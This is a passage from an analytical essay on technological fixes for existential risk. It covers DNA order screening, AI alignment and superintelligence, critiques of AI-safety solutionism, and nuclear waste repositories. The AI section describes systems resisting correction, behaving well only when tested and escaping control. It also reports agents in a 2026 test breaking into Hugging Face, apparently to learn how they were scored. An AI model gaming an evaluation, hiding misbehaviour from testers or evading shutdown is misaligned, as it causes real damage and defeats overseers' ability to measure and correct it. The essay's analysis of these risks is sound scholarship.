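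One of Sandberg's examples supports Cremer and Kemp's doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will be dangerous. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop the stealth bomber. But some dangers are obvious from the purpose of the work, as with experiments to make a pathogen spread more easily. This kind of foresight is enough for some decisions but not for managing technology as a whole.

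The other half of the strategy, delay, has a mixed record. According to Sandberg, bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority makes the decision. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Bans tend to fail against things that are small, cheap and in demand. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because code crosses borders easily. Few people would want an "easy nukes" technology, but it would by definition be small and cheap, two of the traits that make a ban likely to fail.

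Sandbrink and colleagues wrote about delaying risky technologies in their 2022 summary, but in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they wrote that it may help in some cases to "delay or halt" them. This change partly addresses Cremer and Kemp's complaint that researchers rarely discuss stopping a technology altogether.

Whether slower progress is safer is also disputed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) presents a simple model in which small groups gain new capabilities some years after large organisations do. Defenders can use all existing capabilities, while small groups of attackers have only the older ones. If capabilities grow at a rate *g* and the delay is *T* years, the ratio of defence to attack is proportional to (1 + *g*)^*T*. With a delay of 20 years, growth of 2% a year multiplies the defenders' advantage by 1.49,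 and growth of 1% by only 1.22, so slower science helps the attackers catch up.

That conclusion holds only if many defences can make up for one weapon. Nielsen describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which no defence could stop. If there were a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, a better ratio of defences to weapons would not help, and the only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it. He finds that example implausible but takes more seriously the possibility of a self-replicating machine that is easy to make and hard to contain.

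*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues for caution in how quickly people scale up the use of a particular technology. Going slowly gives them time to learn whether it is harmful and to prepare laws, vaccines or other protection, and the harm may be harder to reduce once use is widespread. This caution is compatible with fast science, because a government could follow the advice about one technology and still pay for faster research on defences.

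Differential development cannot completely replace surveillance. Bostrom says it offers no lasting solution where attack remains much easier than defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is similarly pessimistic about it, because defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. The paper therefore asks how governments could design surveillance to reduce large-scale risks with as little abuse and intrusion as possible.

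### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis is a test case for how limited such surveillance could be. Scientists can order custom DNA online, and a malicious customer could try to buy the material for a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing each sequence with a list of known pathogens. Sandberg argues that lists alone are not enough, and that researchers need to develop screening that is better at catching misuse. Screening orders also can't catch people who make DNA on their own benchtop machines. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored suppliers make DNA for everybody, instead of letting people buy their own machines.

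Screening monitors purchases instead of people, so its mistakes are much less serious. If suppliers received a million orders a year and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, a thousand customers would have to explain what they were working on and some would lose a few days, but none would have to wear a camera.

Sandberg applies Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules to protective technologies in general, and DNA screening satisfies the rules moderately well. Researchers can improve its technical core, the comparison of sequences, and can measure part of its performance by submitting disguised orders, though nobody can count the attacks it has prevented. It does worst on the rule that the technology itself should contain most of the causal link between problem and solution, because a supplier's refusal of a dangerous order achieves little if another supplier will accept it.

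The United States has had similar problems with vetting laboratory staff, which became more important after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Institutions there must assess anyone who will handle dangerous pathogens, and federal agencies vet them too. Bostrom identifies two weaknesses. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so an attacker can look for a country with laxer ones, and the rules focus on samples of microbes when information and equipment are increasingly the main concern. Screening has the first weakness whenever a supplier abroad doesn't check its orders, and bench machines are an example of the second.

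Morozov would also question the screeners' assumption that the danger comes from unknown customers. A government weapons programme can make its own DNA, and a respected laboratory that wants to make influenza more transmissible can give a convincing reason for its order. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about protecting powerful institutions applies only if governments adopt screening without also restricting such laboratories' experiments. Bostrom himself wants funders and ethics committees to consider whether a finding would help bioterrorists. Better vaccines and air filtration would reduce some of the remaining risk, because they can protect people from a virus regardless of who released it.

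## Making advanced AI safe, and using it against other risks

Vaccines and filters each protect against one kind of danger, but some researchers hope that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost every intellectual task, could protect against nearly all of them. Many of the same researchers fear that such a system could itself kill everyone. They make two separate claims. The first is that the danger from AI is mainly a technical problem called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The second is that once people had solved alignment, they could use a superintelligence to remove the other existential risks.

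### Why alignment looks like an engineering problem

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A capable AI system with a badly stated goal would also tend to adopt intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any task. If it could improve its own design, it might soon far exceed human abilities. When its developers tried to correct the mistake, the system would have a reason to resist and the means to do so.

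If this reasoning is right, the faults are in the system's goal and its response to correction, and an engineer might fix both. This description omits why companies are building such systems and who will instruct them. Both matter for misuse, which Swoboda and colleagues describe as another route to extinction. A system that faithfully does what its user intends is more dangerous if the user intends to make a biological weapon. Developers therefore also train their systems to refuse some requests, which requires someone to decide which requests should be refused.

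Alignment meets Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules better for today's systems than for a future superintelligence. Developers already have a technical core to improve, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Developers can also count how often a model misbehaves in tests. But a superintelligence might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested, so a good score would not prove it was safe. Alignment techniques also protect only the systems they are applied to, so a careful developer cannot make a careless competitor's system safe.

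The rule about a technical core once counted more heavily against alignment than it does now. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of objections to worrying about AI, quotes a 2015 interview with the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing specific safeguards for AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system about as capable as a person across most tasks) to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Researchers had few systems to experiment on in 2015 and now have many, although perhaps none resembles a superintelligence closely enough.

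### A remedy for all the other risks

Bostrom (2003) gave an early version of the hope that superintelligence would remove other dangers. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that if superintelligence is feasible, people will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble anyway. Once it exists, he wrote, it could help reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may never have to face that danger without its help.

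Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10% chance of ending civilisation. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, and the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. That is a strong reason to develop superintelligence first, but only if hurrying to do so adds little risk. If hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 20%, the total is also 20%, slightly worse than developing nanotechnology first and preparing longer for superintelligence.

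It also assumes that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. Cremer and Kemp suspect the field of this kind of technological determinism. Without that assumption, not building superintelligence is also an option.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make the broadest version of the claim, calling safe superintelligence "a possible meta-solution to all of the other existential threats". They were answering people who would rather spend money and talent on war, climate change or pandemics, and they argue that work on AI safety indirectly helps with those problems too. They say "possible", and they deny that anyone has to choose between AI and other causes. But this reply lets AI safety researchers claim a share in the importance of every other field, and the two explain little about how a superintelligence would remove the other threats.

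It is easy to imagine how a superintelligence could help with some risks. It might design a vaccine in hours or find a safer way to deflect an asteroid, and both are tame problems once stated. Solar geoengineering is harder. A superintelligence could predict regional rainfall far better than current models do, which would answer Hulme's complaint that the technology is unreliable. But it could not calculate how much drought in one country is acceptable in exchange for fewer heatwaves in another, because governments disagree about what they owe each other. They would still have to settle that disagreement if the superintelligence only advised them. Letting it decide for them would mean letting it govern the world, and whoever had chosen its goals would have decided the question in advance.

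### Four years to solve it

OpenAI brought both claims together in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment. It said superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems. The team's goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, would lead the team, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to let it do much of the remaining work.

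A deadline suits a problem that people can finish, and Rittel and Webber thought planners never face such problems. OpenAI had some defence, because it admitted that the team might fail and distinguished the technical challenges from social questions that other people would have to work on. The team chose the technical challenges, hoping they were a tame part of a wicked problem.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, and moved its work to other groups. Sutskever and Leike had already resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Ten months was too short to show much about whether alignment has a technical solution. But the episode does show that the plan depended on a company's willingness to keep paying for safety research when it also had products to sell, and no alignment technique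 could supply that willingness.

### Morozov's "A.G.I.-ism"

A few days before OpenAI announced the team, Morozov (2023) extended his charge of solutionism to AGI in a New York Times essay, *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. He used the term "A.G.I.-ism" for the belief that this technology is inevitable and that a safe version would benefit everyone. His main example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said that AGI "is probably necessary for humanity to survive" because our problems seem too big to solve without better tools.

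Morozov thinks the real risks are political and would remain even if engineers made the technology perfectly safe. Companies might offer cheap services until public bodies depended on them and then raise prices, as Uber did after promoting itself to cities as a replacement for public transport. AI might also help people put up with conditions that governments could change. He cites a 2017 Chicago scheme that rewarded subway passengers for avoiding the busiest hours, although the city could have spent more on its trains instead.

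His other worry is about what an AI system would learn from the records of a university, a hospital or a newspaper. These institutions do many things that nobody measures. A university may keep a class on Renaissance history for a handful of students, and a newspaper may print a report on corruption abroad that hardly anybody reads. If governments used AGI to "fix" these institutions, the AGI might treat such things as waste.

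Morozov made the same complaint about online courses, and alignment does not resolve it. An aligned system would do what the hospital's managers asked, but they might have asked for the wrong thing. If a company claims that AGI will rescue public services, Morozov is right to ask who will own the AGI and what happened to the last technology promoted with such promises.

Morozov is less convincing about people whose main aim is to prevent a disaster. He treats those who fear AGI and those who sell it as sharing one ideology, and some people do both. But one of the two public warnings that open his essay called for a six-month moratorium on developing more advanced systems, and somebody who asks for a moratorium doesn't think the technology is unstoppable. He also dismisses a proposed "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety" and would prefer one for culture and education. Better schools and libraries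 are worth having, but they would not control a dangerous system that a company had already built. He concedes in his last paragraph that AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat". If it may, governments have to deal with that possibility as well as with the politics he describes.

### A charge of solutionism, and its reviewers

In the 2025 commentary *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick accuses AI safety researchers of solutionism. Pi cites the solutionism trap and describes three symptoms of it: assuming that AGI is inevitable, neglecting power, and leaving decisions to experts.

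Pi argues that researchers who take AGI for granted ask how to manage its risks but never whether anyone should build it. Pi cites nuclear weapons and research on human embryos as cases where societies limited research and development itself. The embryo case is the better precedent, because several states built nuclear weapons anyway and still have them. Pi also objects to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes economic output the measure of intelligence.

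The companies trying to build AGI also fund safety research and hire safety researchers. Pi argues that this power over money and jobs influences which questions researchers can ask, so they study how to deploy AGI safely and leave aside whether to develop it. Evaluation, which means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, has similar conflicts of interest. For example, one safety researcher helped draft a California AI bill while running a company that evaluated systems for profit.

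On experts, Pi contrasts two international meetings. The British government's AI Safety Summit was largely closed to the public, and civil society groups had a separate set of events called "AI Fringe". Before a later summit in France, organisers held consultations that drew 200 experts and more than 10,000 contributions from citizens, though most of the views still came from Europe and America.

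Lotje Siffels (2025), of Radboud University in the Netherlands, wrote one of the reviews of the commentary on Qeios, the platform that published it. Siffels thought that Pi had described the three perils well but had not shown that solutionism causes them. Belief in inevitability, for instance, is technological determinism, which is a different mistake. A person may think that AGI can be stopped and still define its dangers too narrowly. Siffels also asked whether the problem of power is inherent in AI safety or would disappear if the evaluators had no ties to the developers. Siffels thought the commentary would work better as a call to make the debate about AGI more democratic.

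Micha Elsner (2025), of Ohio State University, found it hard to see what the commentary added to earlier work on AI and solutionism. Elsner also wondered whether the research Pi wants already exists under other names, since many scholars who oppose these systems avoid the term "AI". If so, the problem may be that officials read one group of researchers and ignore the other.

Both reviewers raise valid objections, but neither objection is fatal. A summit can exclude the public whether or not its experts have misdescribed the problem, so Pi's three complaints need separate evidence and remedies. The complaint about funding is the best supported. Researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on the company for salaries and computing power, and they lost an internal argument about how much safety work it should do.

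### Whether alignment work speeds up the danger

Nielsen takes the danger from superintelligence more seriously than Morozov does, and still thinks much alignment work makes it worse. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the danger comes from the power superintelligence would give, whether people or machines use it. A system that understood biology deeply enough to design new treatments could also help somebody design a pandemic. Many people dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that an AI system would escape human control, though misuse could kill just as many.

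He objects to alignment work because it also makes AI systems easier to sell. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned from Twitter users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Techniques such as RLHF prevent that sort of embarrassment, and customers and governments are more willing to accept the resulting systems. Higher sales then attract more investment, which brings dangerous abilities sooner.

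The safeguards are easy to remove. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars further training an openly available language model, which made it far more helpful to anyone seeking pandemic agents. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) adds the example of Evo 2, a model that researchers trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. They left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model performed badly when asked to produce human viruses. But they published the model and its training code, and warned that further training might undo the precaution. Companies that develop gene therapies have a good commercial reason to undo it, because they need viruses that can enter human cells.

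Nielsen compares alignment to trying to control fire by making matches safe. People instead rely on measures such as safer materials, fire codes and alarms, and he cites an estimate that Americans spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. He calls work to make the world outside the system safe "external alignment". He expects too little of it, because markets supply safety well only when customers quickly notice the harm. Plane crashes are obvious, and deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Asbestos killed people decades after exposure, so the market did little about it, and he thinks many harms from superintelligence will be just as hard to trace.

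The comparison with matches leaves out the fear that led people to work on alignment, which is that a superintelligence, unlike a match, might resist attempts to stop it. Nielsen accepts this danger and wants technical alignment to continue as one part of a larger effort. So the dispute is partly about how much weight to give alignment, and that depends on how much alignment work raises the risk of misuse, which nobody knows. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 10% and the separate chance of a catastrophe through misuse is 5%, for a combined risk of 14.5%. If alignment work halves the first chance but speeds up AI so much that the second rises to 12%, the combined risk rises to 16.4%. If the chance of misuse rises only to 8%, the combined risk falls to 12.6%.

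Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued in 2023 that this work had sped up AI only modestly, because others would soon have done something similar. Nielsen calls his defence thoughtful but unconvincing. The argument is reasonable for a single technique but harder to make for a whole profession, and companies now employ many people to do this work.

Nielsen also argues that alignment can't be solved once and for all. Each new technology, and each new generation of AI systems, would raise the problem again, even for a society of machines that had replaced us. Alignment would therefore have no stopping rule, like the wicked problems Rittel and Webber described, which counts against both the four-year deadline and the "meta-solution". A superintelligence that sped up the discovery of cures would also speed up the discovery of weapons, while the institutions that distribute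 the cures would move at their usual speed. He hopes superintelligence can help increase what he calls the supply of safety, but he doesn't claim to know how.

### Popular objections and the standard of evidence

A simpler complaint than Morozov's or Pi's is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues turned this complaint into an explicit argument and tested its premises. Critics say, for example, that fear of superintelligence attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for why funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a single year, to $25.2 billion. Critics also say that politicians legislate for imaginary futures, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

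Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they allow that there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and organised the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium. Readers can check the evidence for themselves, and it seems sound. But it concerns how much attention each problem gets, not whether researchers have described the danger from AI correctly, which is what Morozov and Pi dispute. The veto gives Morozov's argument some support, since Newsom's reasons included the burden on the state's AI companies.

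Another objection is that AI endangers people only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so governments should address those failings and ignore superintelligence. Weinberg would have called this social engineering. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups could each act sensibly and their results could still be dangerous when combined. A critic could call that a human failing too, but if every bad outcome counts as one, the advice to reduce human failings applies to all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do about AI.

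They also examine the argument that people will have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues pointed out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy was automated. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI system trying to destroy them and turn it off. (He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

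Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence, and they describe the 2023 moratorium letter as an attempt to do so. They doubt that people could intervene afterwards, because a superintelligence might make money on financial markets or persuade people to help it. This reply relies largely on defining a superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything, which would include evading their control. The definition doesn't establish whether any real system would reach that level before somebody stopped it.

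Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study existential risk and AI, was replying to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside, because ignoring a real risk would do far more harm than worrying about a false one.

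Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. For a threat to the whole species, Price suggests a stricter comparison with airlines, which make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. He regards that as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

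One objection is that anyone could then demand action by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that we have to rely on experts to exclude fanciful threats, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, put the chance at about 20% in an interview that Nielsen quotes. Other leading researchers think the danger is absurd, so at least some experts are badly wrong. But under Price's rule, we could ignore the risk only if we were almost certain that Bengio was badly wrong.

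Price's argument is a good answer to people who want to stop discussing the risk, but it gives much less support to alignment as the remedy. The night before the launch, the engineers who warned about *Challenger* asked NASA to wait, not to give them time to invent a better seal. Price's rule also applies to remedies. If alignment work could hasten a catastrophe, as Nielsen fears, its supporters need strong evidence before they dismiss that possibility.

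### The events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and concluded that the agents were probably trying mainly to find out how the test was scoring them. This is a clear case of what Cremer and Kemp call response risk, because the agents did real damage during a test meant to measure how dangerous they were.

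The July attack also partly answers Schmidt's question about whether people would notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. People noticed and intervened, but the victim noticed before the developer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, had predicted that AI systems would have lesser failures before any that could cause extinction, and that people would presumably learn from those failures. The attack fits the first half of his prediction.

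The companies' behaviour since then gives some support to the second half. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had enough additional safeguards. That month Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators even if nobody else did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

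None of these measures is a technological fix. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that researchers who feared AI seldom discussed how to stop developing it, but that is now out of date. The 2023 letter asked for a moratorium, Nielsen wants new institutions, and two leading companies have endorsed a slower pace. Technical work is still important, since OpenAI's pause is meant to last until engineers have built better safeguards.

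Pi's complaint about power has held up better. OpenAI chose when to stop training, and it will also judge when its safeguards are good enough to resume. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Independent auditors would partly answer Siffels's question about evaluators with no ties to the developers. But an auditor who finds a danger and cannot stop the project is in the same position as the company ethics boards Green described, which had no veto.

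## Burying nuclear waste for 10,000 years and longer

Governments have spent decades planning how to bury nuclear waste, and their plans have to work for thousands of years. A leaking repository could poison local wells but would not end civilisation, so waste burial is a better test of long-term planning than of existential risk research. Engineers have already dug the tunnels, and one repository in the United States has taken waste since 1999.

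### Why the waste stays dangerous

Spent reactor fuel contains radioactive substances that decay at very different rates. Caesium-137, which causes much of the early danger, loses half its atoms every 30 years, so only about a thousandth of it remains after 300 years. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to halve, which leaves three-quarters of it after 10,000 years and about 6% after 100,000. By then, according to Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime*, spent fuel is about as radioactive as natural uranium ore.

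No government has lasted close to 10,000 years. Engineers therefore look for rock that has barely changed for millions of years, and try to build a repository there that nobody needs to look after.

### Onkalo, barrier by barrier

Finland began planning its repository in 1983 and started digging in 2004, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Finlandia acerca a Onkalo a su apertura*. The repository, called Onkalo (Finnish for "cavity"), lies beside the Olkiluoto nuclear power station on the west coast. Posiva, owned by the two utilities that produce the waste, chose the site because the rock lets little water through and the area has hardly any earthquakes (reasons given in ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares*, 2026).

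The fuel first cools for 20 to 50 years in pools of water at the power stations. Machines then dry it and seal it in a canister, which OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* describes in detail. Its cast-iron core bears the load, and its copper shell, 5 cm thick, resists corrosion. A canister for fuel from the two older Olkiluoto reactors is 4.75 metres long and weighs 24.5 tonnes.

Each canister goes into its own hole in the floor of a tunnel about 430 metres down. Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026) reports that the first hole took about ten hours to drill and is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide. Blocks of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, fill the space around the canister. The swollen clay leaves no channel for water to flow through, so anything corrosive can reach the copper only extremely slowly. More clay fills the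 tunnel, and a reinforced concrete plug closes it. If a canister leaks anyway, the clay holds back much of what escapes, and the rest has to pass through 1.9-billion-year-old rock to reach the surface.

This is defence in layers, which Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg also recommend against extinction. In both cases, one cause can damage several layers. An ice sheet will probably cover Finland again within the next 100,000 years. Its meltwater would contain very little salt, so it could wash the bentonite away. Groundwater would then bring sulphide, which corrodes copper, to the canister much faster.

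Experts have disputed the materials too. In 2018 a Swedish court reviewing a very similar design said it needed more evidence about copper corrosion, because some researchers believed copper corrodes faster without oxygen than the designers had assumed. The Swedish government approved the design anyway in 2022. In Finland the main doubt was about the clay. *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, by the Finnish nuclear regulator STUK, explains that Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans, and that in December 2025 STUK was still waiting for proof that the new clay would work. By then STUK was two years past its original deadline. It gave its approval in August 2026.

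The Finnish government granted Posiva an operating licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for a spent fuel repository. Posiva has not announced a starting date and cannot bury anything until STUK has made a final inspection, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. It expires at the end of 2070, but Posiva expects to keep burying canisters until the 2120s, so a government two generations from now will have to renew it. Posiva must also keep records for the state, which takes over responsibility for the fuel once the tunnels are closed.

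### Warning signs for the year 12,000

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies in a bed of salt about 655 metres below the New Mexico desert. It takes tools, gloves, sludge and other plutonium-contaminated waste from the American nuclear weapons programme. Salt creeps under pressure, so it should slowly close around the drums and seal them in.

The US Environmental Protection Agency limited how much radioactivity may escape from such a site in the 10,000 years after it closes. The operator has to calculate that far ahead, although three-quarters of the plutonium-239 will still be there at the end of the period. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports that accidental human intrusion seemed to be the only credible way for the waste to get out. The area has oil, gas and potash, and someone who did not know about the repository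 could drill through it. The agency therefore required the most permanent markers practicable. The operator could assume that the markers would make accidental drilling less likely, but not that they would rule it out.

Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed the site's safety, first asked four teams of experts to imagine who might live in the area over the next 10,000 years. One team published its work as *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?* (Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues). Another team expected drilling for oil and minerals to end within about 300 years of closure, because people would have used up the oil or stopped needing it. A third thought somebody might dig a deep tunnel between two cities and run into the waste. Two of the four advised against marking the site, because markers would attract curious people.

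Sandia then asked 13 other specialists, including linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and an artist, to design the markers. They worked in two teams, and both wanted the site marked. Team A proposed "Menacing Earthworks", huge jagged banks of earth around an empty square, meant to make visitors uneasy whatever language they spoke. Inside, stone walls would carry warnings in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, with space for a later society to add its own. Rooms buried in the corner banks would hold fuller explanations on stone slabs, with doorways too small for anyone to remove a slab intact. The builders would use cheap materials in awkward shapes to discourage theft.

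Team B put more trust in pictures. Team A pointed out that people today recognise the animals in cave paintings but don't know what the painters meant by them, so it preferred writing and drawings of frightened faces. The team assumed that someone would always be able to read an old script, because literacy has not died out in the 6,000 years since it began.

Team B also insisted that the warnings be true. It wanted to mark only the ground directly above the waste instead of the whole 16-square-mile site, because people who drilled in a marked area and found no waste would stop believing the other warnings. It also wanted buried markers, in case people or the weather destroyed those on the surface.

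Sandia had also asked the teams how likely people were to obey a warning they had understood, and neither team gave a figure. The regulations concern only accidental intrusion, and anyone who understands the warning and digs anyway does so on purpose. "If the message is understood, our job is completed," Team A wrote. The designers had good legal grounds for this, but it comes close to the fault that Morozov describes. They worked on the more tractable problem of making people understand the warning and set aside the harder one of making them stay away, even though robbers have broken into many tombs they knew were forbidden.

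### The drum that burst

WIPP is meant to contain its waste for 10,000 years, but it leaked 15 years after it opened, when a drum burst underground on 14 February 2014. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid, instead of the mineral absorbent they should have used. The litter reacted with the nitrates and heated up until the drum burst. Small amounts of plutonium and americium got past the filters and reached the surface, and about 20 workers received low doses. The repository stayed closed until January 2017.

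The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti later blamed haste as well as cat litter. In *Waste Makes Haste* (2018) he described a campaign to remove 3,706 cubic metres of waste from Los Alamos by mid-2014. The state of New Mexico had reasonably wanted the drums gone after a wildfire came close to them. But the campaign led managers to measure progress by the volume shipped, regardless of how safely the drums were packed.

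The accident is poor evidence about whether salt can hold plutonium for 10,000 years, because the drum burst in an open mine, with workers handling waste and fans blowing air up to the surface. After closure there will be no fans, the shafts will be sealed, and the salt will have closed around the drums. It would therefore be a mistake to extrapolate from one release every 15 years to 667 in 10,000 years. The accident is much better evidence about the decades before closure, when safety depends on people following instructions, and about the reliability of the safety case. If the safety case left out a reaction between two materials in the same drum, its longer-term calculations may have left something out too, and that error would take longer to discover.

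### Sealing the waste or looking after it

According to HeadTopics' *Finlandia*, Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, supports burial because the pools that hold Finland's spent fuel need constant supervision, which each generation has to pass to the next. He argues that Onkalo would end the need for supervision, so the people who used the electricity would have dealt with the waste themselves.

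Critics answer that sealing the waste also takes a choice away from later generations, who may know more about geology, find a use for the fuel or discover a leak. Their best example is the Asse II mine in Germany. Between 1967 and 1978, operators put about 126,000 containers of waste into this old salt mine, many of them tipped in and covered. Water later began to leak into the mine, and in 2013 the German parliament ordered the operator to remove the waste, which will cost billions of euros. The people who chose Asse thought it was suitable, although it was a worn-out mine full of cavities that nobody would choose today.

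France has tried to satisfy both sides. Cigéo, a planned repository in clay 500 metres below the village of Bure, would take the country's most dangerous waste. Parliament ordered research in 1991 and chose deep burial in 2006, on condition that it remained reversible for at least 100 years (nuclear-news, *Cigéo*, 2026). A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations to continue with the repository or to reconsider and change earlier choices. Operators must be able to retrieve waste packages during the reversible period, and only a new law can allow final closure.

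A public inquiry in 2026 drew 3,166 contributions, 1,528 in favour and 1,548 against. Contributors chose to take part, so these figures do not measure French opinion, but they show how little those who care most agree. The commissioners supported the project. They asked that Parliament receive a review of reversibility every five years, that a pilot phase be limited to 6,000 packages, and that research on long-term storage continue, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*. Opponents had gone to court to seek 90 days instead of 45 to study a file of more than 10,000 pages, as Boursorama's *Déchets radioactifs* reported, and they called the process a democratic masquerade. The government may authorise construction in 2027, and the first packages could arrive in 2050.

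The promise of reversibility is weaker if nobody has set aside the money to carry it out. The official estimate for Cigéo is €33.36 billion, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires*, but Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) reports that there is no funding for retrieving packages or for monitoring the site after closure. A later generation that decided to retrieve the waste would have the legal right to do so but would have to find the money itself.

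Supporters of "rolling stewardship", among them Gordon Edwards of the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, go further and want to keep the waste in strong, monitored containers that people can reach, repair and replace. Each generation would train the next and formally hand over responsibility, until somebody finds a way to make the waste harmless. Supporters regard burial as abandonment because, they argue, people tend to forget what they have buried.

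But this plan also assumes that institutions will last. If each generation looked after the waste for 20 years, there would be 500 handovers in 10,000 years. If each handover had a 99.9% chance of going well, there would still be a 39% chance that at least one failed. At 99% each, that chance would be over 99%.

A failed handover is not always a disaster, since the next generation could still repair the damage if the containers held. In February 2022 Russian soldiers occupied the Chernobyl site, where thousands of spent fuel assemblies are stored, and the site later lost outside power for several days. The fuel was old and cool enough to come to no harm, but a collapse that lasted a century would be more dangerous.

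Burial also needs reliable institutions, but for a shorter time. Finland has been independent for 109 years, and Onkalo needs the Finnish state to stay competent for about another hundred. Stewardship needs every later government to be competent until the waste is no longer dangerous or someone invents a way to make it harmless. On present knowledge, the safer choice is therefore burial with a long reversible period at the start, when detectable mistakes are most likely to appear.

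### What the Finnish experts did about ignorance

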